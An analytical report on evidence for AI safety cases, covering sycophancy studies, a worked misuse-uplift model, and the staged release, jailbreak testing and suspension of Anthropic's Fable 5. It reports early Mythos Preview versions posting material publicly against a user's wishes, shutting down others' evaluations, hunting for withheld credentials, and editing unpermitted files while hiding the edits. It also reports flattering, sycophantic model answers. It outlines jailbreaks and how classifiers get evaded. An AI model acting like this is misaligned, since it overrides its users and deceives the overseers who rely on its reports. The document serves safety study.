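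Independent measurements suggest that ordinary sycophancy is still common across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading chat models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend since 2024. Their measure wouldn't detect a fall in gushing praise if the balance of arguments stayed the same, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.

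Reducing sycophancy can make a chatbot worse in other ways. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced the sycophancy, but GPT-6 Astra then failed the test's standards for warmth in 15.5% of cases, up from 0.9%. In a trial that measured only sycophancy, the instruction would have looked like a success.

Some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

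## How misuse data enters a safety case: a worked proposal from 2025

OpenAI collected plenty of data in its trial of GPT-4o, but it had not decided beforehand which results would show that the model was unsafe. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that first sets a limit on the harm it will accept, then works out which measurements would show whether its model stays within that limit.

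The top claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected large-scale harm, which the developer can measure in deaths or money. The detailed argument covers one route to harm and one kind of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A separate claim, based on experts' reading of capability tests, is that the model cannot push the risk over the threshold in any other way. This claim is broad because it must rule out serious help to criminal gangs and intelligence services.

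Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has a similar outline. It relies on an inability argument until a model gains dangerous capabilities, and on protections after that. Clymer and colleagues add a way to translate test results into a level of risk. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of their proposal, explains that this lets a developer set thresholds and make its decisions about access transparent. Such a threshold is a decision rule, and OpenAI never published one for GPT-2 or GPT-3.

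### Measuring the effort of misuse

The method measures safeguards by how much time they add to a misuse attempt. Few people will spend a year trying to cause a disaster, so a safeguard that adds months of work should stop most attempts, even if a determined expert could eventually get past it.

To measure the added time, experts on the threat write harmful requests that represent the steps an attacker would need help with. A red team tries to get useful answers from the protected model, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled over time. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

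The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to test anything else. A second team estimates how long it takes to get back in after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the first team's totals.

These results mean little if the testers are lazy or less skilled than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to pay large sums for success and to drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. Testers should not own shares in the company either, since a shareholder would profit if the model passed.

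### From effort to expected harm

The expected harm per year is

*a* × *D* × (average chance of success)

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of trying. The chance of success depends on how long a person persists, so the developer averages it over everyone who tries: ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how common that amount of persistence is.

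The developer estimates *p*(*t*) for a world without the assistant and for one with an unprotected assistant. It gets the curve for the protected assistant by adding the delay that the red team measured. Suppose an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and can use *Q* of them per day. With no safeguards that takes *r*/*Q* days, and with safeguards it takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time. So

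*p*(protected, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(unprotected, after *r*/*Q* days)

The "uplift" is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the second quantity contains the curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because no protected model could then ever add any harm.)

The following numbers are invented. Novices make 100 attempts a year, and each success does $1 billion of damage. The red team's results imply that safeguards add two months of delay for every month of useful work, so someone who persists for 12 months gets only as far as they would have in four months with an unprotected model.

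| How long the person persists | Attempts a year | Chance of success, no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | 0.075 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| **Expected damage a year** | | $75 million | $570 million | $100 million |

The assistant adds $495 million a year to the expected damage without safeguards and $25 million with them. If the developer's threshold is $50 million, the assistant with safeguards passes.

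All of the added $25 million comes from the five people who persist for a year. If there were ten of them, the uplift would be $50 million and the developer would have no margin left. The conclusion therefore depends on how many attackers are this persistent, which is one of the hardest figures in the table to estimate.

### When the safeguards fail

The developer in the proposal follows three policies. It does not deploy a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps testers working after release, with months to search and access to whatever methods are circulating among real attackers. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards within a month or restricts access.

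Parts of this already exist. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report possible holes in Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. An Anthropic report on its safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers human red-teaming, a bug bounty and how effective its rapid response to jailbreaks is.

The developer must also show that the risk would stay under the threshold for a month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on any request. In their example, attackers still need time to use the answers, so the risk takes three months to cross the threshold and a one-month response is fast enough.

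The invented example has no such margin. After a bad jailbreak, people already partway through an attempt would immediately progress three times as fast, and the expected number of successes would jump from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. The assistant would then add damage at a rate of $225 million a year, rising towards $495 million as new people began attempts without safeguards. The developer meets its limit on an ordinary day but can't promise to meet it in the month after a bad jailbreak, so its safety case fails.

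The developer could still defend a limited trial, although it could not defend general release. If vetting kept out nine in ten of these attackers, ten attempts a year would remain, and even a complete and permanent failure of the safeguards would add only $49.5 million.

The trial would provide almost no evidence about misuse. Over three months, the developer should expect two or three attempts and 0.0025 successes, compared with about 0.014 successes if there were no safeguards. The trial would therefore almost certainly have no successes whether or not the safeguards worked.

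### Where each number could come from

| What the developer needs to know | Best source |
|---|---|
| How often safeguards block harmless requests | Limited deployment |
| What ordinary use looks like | Limited deployment |
| How quickly staff repair a reported hole | Limited deployment, or a drill |
| How long it takes to get past the safeguards | Paid testers |
| How long it takes to return after a ban | Paid testers, with an expert's allowance for illegal methods |
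| How much the unprotected model helps | Capability tests and expert judgement |
| How many people attempt misuse | Real attackers |
| How long they persist | Real attackers |
| Whether they ask for what the experts expected | Real attackers |

The formula for expected harm includes none of the facts that a limited deployment supplies, but the developer still needs them. An uneventful trial may never test the response time, which is one reason to practise with drills before release, as Clymer and colleagues advise.

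The proposal relies on expert surveys to estimate the number of attempts and the attackers' persistence. It also assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, which seems doubtful, since more people may try a crime if a model makes it easier. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false and recommend erring on the side of caution, though they warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf".

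*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* applies a similar model to the real threat of worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. In its pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters estimated the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made elite hacking tools widely available. These estimates are informed guesses, and data from vetted users of a new model would do little to correct them.

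The developer can at least plan for wrong guesses. In a dynamic safety case, a form of the living document that Buhl and colleagues recommend, each claim has an indicator with a set limit. In the invented example, the developer could reopen the case if testers needed less than two extra months per month of work, if a repair took longer than a month, or if the developer detected more than 100 attempts in a year. The last indicator is the weakest, because the developer counts only the attempts it catches.

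### What real attackers have shown

Most public evidence about attackers comes from models that anyone could use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company finds misuse: its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Three findings from 2026 show what this work can and can't contribute to a safety case.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the largest set of cases. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which misused generally available models. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

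Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used about as many hacking techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because the attackers had set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out much of the operation by itself.

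Anthropic responded by expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques most associated with high-risk accounts, and began work on detecting this kind of automation. It also introduced real-time blocking on its most capable models and a programme to verify defenders who need help with work that could be used for attack or defence.

The finding about automation casts doubt on the structure of the uplift model as well as its numbers. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker can use only a fixed number of answers per day, which is plausible for someone who reads the answers and then carries them out by hand, but much less so for an agent that works continuously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intruder who used a single stolen access token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Clymer and colleagues leave attacks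 that fast to future work.

The same September 2026 report describes an operation that Anthropic identified only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Claude to produce propaganda that a local radio station broadcast every day. Most of it looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Claude refused the most aggressive request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detectors based on the operation's behavior.

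Again, the model was generally available. Vetting might have caught this user, but a classifier that checks one request at a time would probably have had trouble doing so, because a slanted news story looks much the same whether a reporter or an intelligence service requests it. Nobody knows how many similar operations outside investigators have missed.

In the third case, a Russian-speaking criminal tried to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, trying more than a dozen approaches and attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed, though the attacker stole one AI vendor's access keys, including keys to several developers' models. The Claude models used in these operations were public. Anthropic does not explain how it noticed this attacker or which safeguard it changed afterwards. It says only,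 in general terms, that it used what it learned from all such cases.

This matters for limited deployment because a restricted model is also a target. Other groups in the report used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to run attacks for weeks, and their activity appeared under the customers' names. A developer can vet a hospital or a bank thoroughly and still serve whoever has stolen its key. Vetted access may therefore expose the developer to more real attackers than it intended, but the developer can learn from them only if it monitors trusted accounts as closely as unknown ones.

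None of these cases supplies the missing number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The increase could come from more misuse, more users or stricter enforcement, and nobody can work out a rate of dangerous attempts from it.

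The evidence also comes mostly from weaker models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in the period, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their answers). Guru and colleagues suggest that misuse of public models indicates how attackers will use stronger ones such as Claude Mythos Preview. This is a sensible starting point, but what OpenAI learned from GPT-2 prepared it poorly for GPT-3.

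### The engineers' complaint

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who specialise in safety-critical engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers use the term "safety case" but have left out much of the method. Their criticism is mainly of the 2024 papers by Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and they maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and address whether the developer may deploy it.

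Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the test planes did not crash. An AI safety case that reports only the absence of bad results risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

This criticism applies only partly to the misuse proposal, because its developer keeps testing and revising after release. But the proposal's main argument concerns protections added around a model that is already dangerous. Clymer and colleagues discuss removing dangerous material from the training data only in an appendix, where they doubt it would work well because the same knowledge often has legitimate uses. The kind of safety case Feakins and colleagues want would also cover the decision about whether to remove that material, the reasons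 for it, and the remaining risk.

The comparison with aircraft is somewhat unfair to AI developers. An aircraft engineer can usually calculate the effect of a stronger wing, but nobody can calculate in the same way how a change in training data will affect a language model's answers. AI developers therefore have to get more of their evidence from tests and trials. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for such systems.

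Their criticism is still a useful warning about limited deployment, because a trial without incidents is like a test flight without a crash. They recommend a hazard log, a running list of known dangers that an organisation can use to assign and track work to reduce them. A developer keeping one would have to link each failure report from a trial to a change in the system or a recorded decision to accept the risk. Practical experience may also help. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on Anthropic's pilot report about the risk of sabotage by its own models, work on real deployments exposed critical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

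Feakins and colleagues also object to the scope of these arguments. The 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues covers catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault is a hazard only at that scale. They give sycophancy as an example of a problem that such definitions exclude. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 could have passed a safety case against large-scale misuse without anyone checking whether it flattered people.

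## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5: from vetted defenders to the public

In 2026 Anthropic released one class of model to three groups in turn: its own staff from 24 February, about 50 partner organisations from 7 April, and the public from 9 June. These "Mythos-class" models are unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks, so a careless general release could do serious damage. The order of release matches what supporters of limited deployment recommend, but it worked as they describe only if each group's use gave Anthropic evidence it needed before admitting the next group.

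In June Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview, which staff and partners had been using, with a slightly stronger model. It released the new model to partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to the public as Claude Fable 5, which adds classifiers that stop it from doing most work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

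### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the company withheld the model from the public largely because of its hacking skills. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with very little human help. Attackers could use that skill as easily as defenders could. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The programme's main purpose was to give defenders a head start.

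Anthropic also wrote that the findings in the system card would inform the release of later models and their safeguards. The card came out on the day Anthropic announced the partner programme, Project Glasswing, so those findings came from tests, staff use and a small outside pilot, not from the programme itself. Anthropic did not present Project Glasswing as a way to measure misuse, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed misuse trial. But the company still needed evidence about misuse before it could open the model to the public.

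Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, and the company published no test for lifting it. It said only that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

### What staff use revealed

Anthropic used to give staff a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview seemed capable enough to damage the company's own systems, so Anthropic added a 24-hour review. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it as an agent in internal tools. Researchers ran about a dozen quick assessments, found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead.

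A few dozen significant incidents then occurred while staff were using the model. A staff member asked an early version to prepare technical material, and it posted the material on a public web page against that person's wishes. A researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Early versions also searched computers for passwords and access keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In a few cases they seemed to hide what they had done. One used a flaw to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by means people didn't want.

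The 24-hour review missed the worst of this behaviour. Anthropic explains that the incidents happened mostly in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate with its automated tester. It adds that a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company does, and that the deadline made them more likely to look for blatant failures.

The worst actions were also very rare. Monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code. Anthropic does not give the number of transcripts, but it must have scanned more than a million to find any cover-ups at that rate. Its whole assessment generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and a one-in-a-million fault would probably not appear in that many ordinary sessions. The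 tests are designed to tempt the model to misbehave, so each is more likely than an ordinary session to reveal a fault, but they cover only the temptations that somebody thought of.

This is better evidence than OpenAI's account of GPT-3 that real use reveals what tests miss, because Anthropic described the incidents and published rates. However, a better test might have caught some of the failures. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar shortcuts during training but could not tell how they would carry over to real work, and it has since added tests aimed at this behaviour. Anthropic still thinks such behaviour is hard to evaluate fully outside real use.

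The sampling objection is fairly weak here. Anthropic's staff are very different from criminal users, but these failures were accidental and didn't require a hostile user. A model that shuts down the wrong jobs for an Anthropic researcher could do the same for an engineer at a bank.

Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response to these incidents, and added technical barriers after versions of the model put confidential material on pages that outsiders could open. It also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. It still released the model to partners, judging that the benefits to defenders justified a risk that seemed manageable. The company had not said beforehand how many incidents, or how serious, would have stopped the release.

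Anthropic says it has seen no clear cover-ups by the final version, but this offers only limited reassurance. By the rule of three, a million transcripts without a cover-up would only show that the rate is probably below three in a million, and the rate for earlier versions was already below one in a million. Monitoring alone could not show an improvement unless staff had used the final version for several million sessions, so the evidence that it is better comes mainly from Anthropic's tests.

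A small pilot with outside partners before the April release produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind. This is also weak evidence, because a small pilot would probably not include a one-in-a-million event and Anthropic describes automatic monitoring only for its own staff's sessions.

### What the partners found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme, reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus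 4.6.

Anthropic has not published an independent check of the partners' total. Its published check covers a separate project, in which Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs.

| Open-source scan, to 22 May 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| High or critical, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms, or in a few cases by Anthropic | 1,752 |
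| Real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| High or critical, and reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Reported and already fixed | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. Anthropic projects from these rates that the scan has found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. The projection assumes that the 1,752 are typical of the rest, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose them. The partners' total might also shrink if outsiders checked it, or the partners might already have removed the false and exaggerated reports.

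The value of a head start depends more on how many flaws are fixed than on how many are found. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Some asked the company to slow down to give them more time to write fixes, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Anthropic adds that it was still early in the 90 days that security researchers conventionally allow before publishing a flaw, and that its count probably missed some unannounced fixes.

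Fable 5 launched 63 days after Project Glasswing was announced, a gap shorter than that 90-day period. If Fable 5 had offered the same hacking skills as Mythos Preview, many flaws could still have been unpatched when attackers got access to it. Anthropic said the classifiers would withhold those skills from the public. The head start therefore depended partly on the classifiers, which the partners were not testing.

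### Classifiers that watched without blocking

Anthropic did run misuse classifiers on the partners' traffic. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works. They looked for three kinds of request:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, which almost never have an innocent purpose.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), which defenders sometimes need but which could do serious harm in the wrong hands.
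- Ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which are usually harmless.

The probes recorded what they flagged but blocked nothing, because Anthropic wanted trusted defenders to be able to use the model's full abilities. It planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual uses in later public models.

Monitoring sessions without blocking them is a good way to study false alarms. When a classifier blocks a session, the developer never sees how it would have continued. If the session continues, a reviewer can read the rest and judge whether the flagged request was part of ordinary defensive work. The developer can also use the same records to calculate how many sessions a stricter or looser setting would have stopped, without inconveniencing anyone.

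Partners can also provide some evidence about what the probes miss. They have legitimate reasons to write exploits, so their sessions contain real examples of work that a public model should refuse. If the probes missed many of these undisguised examples, Anthropic would know the probes were too weak to release.

But the partners' false alarm rate would poorly predict the public's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 60% of harmless sessions about security and 1% of all other harmless sessions. If one in 50 public sessions is about security and all are harmless, the classifier will flag about 2.2% of them, and nearly half of those flags will be on sessions unrelated to security. A trial limited to cybersecurity could measure only the 60% rate.

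It provides even less evidence about attackers. As the invented chatbot example showed, a vetted group without attackers produces no successful attacks, however long the trial lasts. People also have no reason to work round a classifier that never blocks them. Attackers who meet a refusal will rephrase the request, split it into smaller pieces or invent an innocent excuse. Partners had no need to disguise their requests, so their traffic could not show whether the probes would recognise a disguised attack.

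News reports in April 2026 described unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. If those reports are right, people outside the partner group may have used the model, and Anthropic did not fully know who its users were.

Anthropic accepted a similar limit for the classifiers meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It normally tests these classifiers with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past them, and with threat intelligence about real attackers. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that, because of the unusual nature of the release, both would rely on its generally available models. In other words, it did not expect to learn much about attackers from a model that so few people could use.

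Neither the May update nor the June launch announcement gives the number of times the probes flagged partners or the share of those flags that were false alarms. Anthropic may have used such figures internally, but outsiders can't tell whether the figures affected the design of Fable 5. The public safeguards also work differently. The card for Mythos Preview describes only probes. In Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second, more capable classifier, which helps decide whether to block it.

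### The evidence for a public release

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, it launched Fable 5 and announced that the model's safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Both statements can be true, because in the month before launch the company had doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. But it had not published the standard the safeguards had to meet, so nobody outside the company could check whether they had met it.

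The evidence, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, comes mostly from people or programs deliberately trying to break the safeguards. The worst outcome would be a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks, whereas a task-specific jailbreak unlocks only one.

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
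| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some attacks of several steps |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
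| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 |

The launch announcement mentions a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. Nearly all of that time went into attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5 as readers might assume. The safeguards were similar and used the same classifier as Fable 5's, but a different probe. The average attempt also lasted only about 36 seconds. Some participants may have worked on a single attack for days, but most attempts must have been quick, and the hardest attacks to stop are usually slow. Anthropic also lists as limitations that participants could not automate their attacks heavily or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

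The private contest targeted Fable 5 itself but was much smaller. If the submissions were independent, zero successes in 2,000 would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.15%, or 150 successes in 100,000 attempts. Anthropic sensibly tried both many attacks on a similar system and a few on the real one. The results support each other, but they aren't equivalent to 100,000 attacks on Fable 5.

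The AI Security Institute's results are the most worrying. Within a few hours, its testers found a way to get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic wrote that it expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The institute's interim result does not clearly contradict that, because its testers had not found a universal method for long attacks. But it gives little reason to think the safeguards would last for months.

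The comparison with earlier models is the strongest part of the case. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of its tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, but only 5% on Fable 5. The tasks were mostly simple, and the attacker could start again after a block, as a real one would. But Anthropic built this attacker as part of its work to improve the classifiers, and trained the classifiers on attacks from automated systems. The classifiers may therefore do better against this attacker than against an outsider who uses different methods. OpenAI's reliance on thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o trial had a similar weakness.

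Anthropic also tested whether the classifiers could recognise undisguised attacks. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write exploits for flaws in the code that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Flagging an attempt took 27 turns on average, so an attacker could get a fair amount of work done before being blocked.

Anthropic also reported that the safeguards sent requests to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure gives some indication of how often the safeguards inconvenience users, but it doesn't measure how many attacks get through. It isn't a false alarm rate either, because it counts correct and mistaken flags together. Dangerous sessions are probably so rare that nearly all the flags fell on harmless ones. Anthropic could accept so many false alarms because Opus 4.8 still answers most of the people affected, whereas a refusal would give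 them no answer.

None of the published evidence that the safeguards would resist attack came from the partners. Neither the launch announcement nor the card's cybersecurity chapter cites their traffic for this purpose. The 5% figure can't have come mainly from them either. They had agreed to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, and Fable 5's classifiers would have flagged a large share of such sessions. Anthropic calls the figure "early data" without saying whose sessions it covers. The sessions probably belonged to staff or to customers who tried Fable 5 before launch, such as the payments company Stripe.

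The ten thousand serious vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing are strong evidence that the model's hacking skills work outside the laboratory, and they strengthened the argument that a public version needed safeguards. But the project provided no evidence that the safeguards worked, because the partners had tested a dangerous model without them. Anthropic was about to release a similar model whose safety depended on those safeguards.

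### Three days of general release

Fable 5's safeguards annoyed security professionals from the start. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, told the trade publication CSO that the system had sent his routine work to Opus 4.8, including defensive tasks such as incident response and basic forensics. One expert's first impressions can't establish how often this happened, but Anthropic had admitted that it set the classifiers to block harmless requests too often. An average rate below 5% could also mean constant interruptions for people in a few professions.

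In response to users, Anthropic quickly reversed its decision to hide some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had launched with extra safeguards against using it to develop rival AI models, and users could not tell when these took effect. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's explanation that users can probe visible safeguards, which therefore take longer to make robust. Hidden ones let Anthropic launch quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic apologised, called the decision "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to tell users whenever a safeguard took effect, but warned that visible safeguards would cause more false alarms while it improved them. Willison (2026) linked to the apology on 11 June, two days after launch.

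The next day the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI models.

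According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which mostly consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

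Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company tested weaker models and found that several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Comparing against weaker models is the right way to judge harm, because a bypass adds very little expected damage if what it unlocks is already freely available.

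The bypass also showed that the classifiers had failed to stop something Anthropic meant them to stop, and the government had reason to ask whether the same trick would work for more dangerous requests. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many probably harmless tasks as a safety margin, and that the Amazon researchers had reached only tasks within that margin. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, suspending a product with hundreds of millions of users was probably excessive. But this account comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting the order lifted.

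Amazon is also a Glasswing partner. Its report illustrates a gap in the partner stage, which could not test whether users could get around blocks on cybersecurity work because Mythos Preview had none.

### The repair and the return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, a few days after it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company therefore produced a repair within 18 days of the order, faster than the one month that Clymer and Weinbaum assume for their hypothetical developer. The comparison is slightly generous to Anthropic, because the model was offline during the repair and much of the company's attention was on a single known technique. Repairing a live system while attackers shared a new jailbreak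 would be harder.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, adding to the many false alarms Anthropic had already chosen to accept so it could launch quickly.

The dispute exposed the lack of a decision rule. Nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer or a government should withdraw a model. Anthropic proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to judge each jailbreak on four points:

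- How far it takes the user beyond existing tools.
- How many different kinds of attack it unlocks.
- How much skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
- How easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. With a scale like this, both sides would have had something more precise to argue about in June, though it still needs a threshold above which access ends. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying a defence as soon as it confirms their severity. It also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

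General release gave Anthropic a way to collect evidence that it did not have during the partner stage. From launch, Anthropic required all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' data, to be stored for 30 days. Some attacks consist of many requests that look innocent individually, so reviewers can recognise them only by reading old sessions together. The company says it will use the records to detect such attacks and reduce false alarms.

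### What changed by September

After the return, most of Anthropic's published changes to the safeguards reduced false alarms. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The update let Fable 5 help with more of users' everyday questions about laboratory results or symptoms.

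On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), the new safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they still blocked more than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking than its predecessor. The company reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

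Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which is most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to do less than three months earlier. Fable 5 also wrote an exploit for them, and Anthropic's classifiers should still block that kind of work. Allowing the searches supports Anthropic's claim that the suspension concerned fairly harmless behaviour, but it also suggests that the company's original rule was too strict.

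Anthropic made the change because it believes source code mostly helps defenders. A company can read the code of its own products, while an outsider usually has only the compiled program, which computers run but people find hard to read. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs. This distinction works well for private software but less well for open-source software, whose code attackers can read too. In May, open-source maintainers were already struggling to fix flaws as quickly as Mythos Preview found them.

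Anthropic also gave more customers indirect access to the stronger form of the model through Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. All Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, but they can use the model through it only for that task. This is another kind of limited deployment, in which the developer restricts what the model can be used for more than who can use it.

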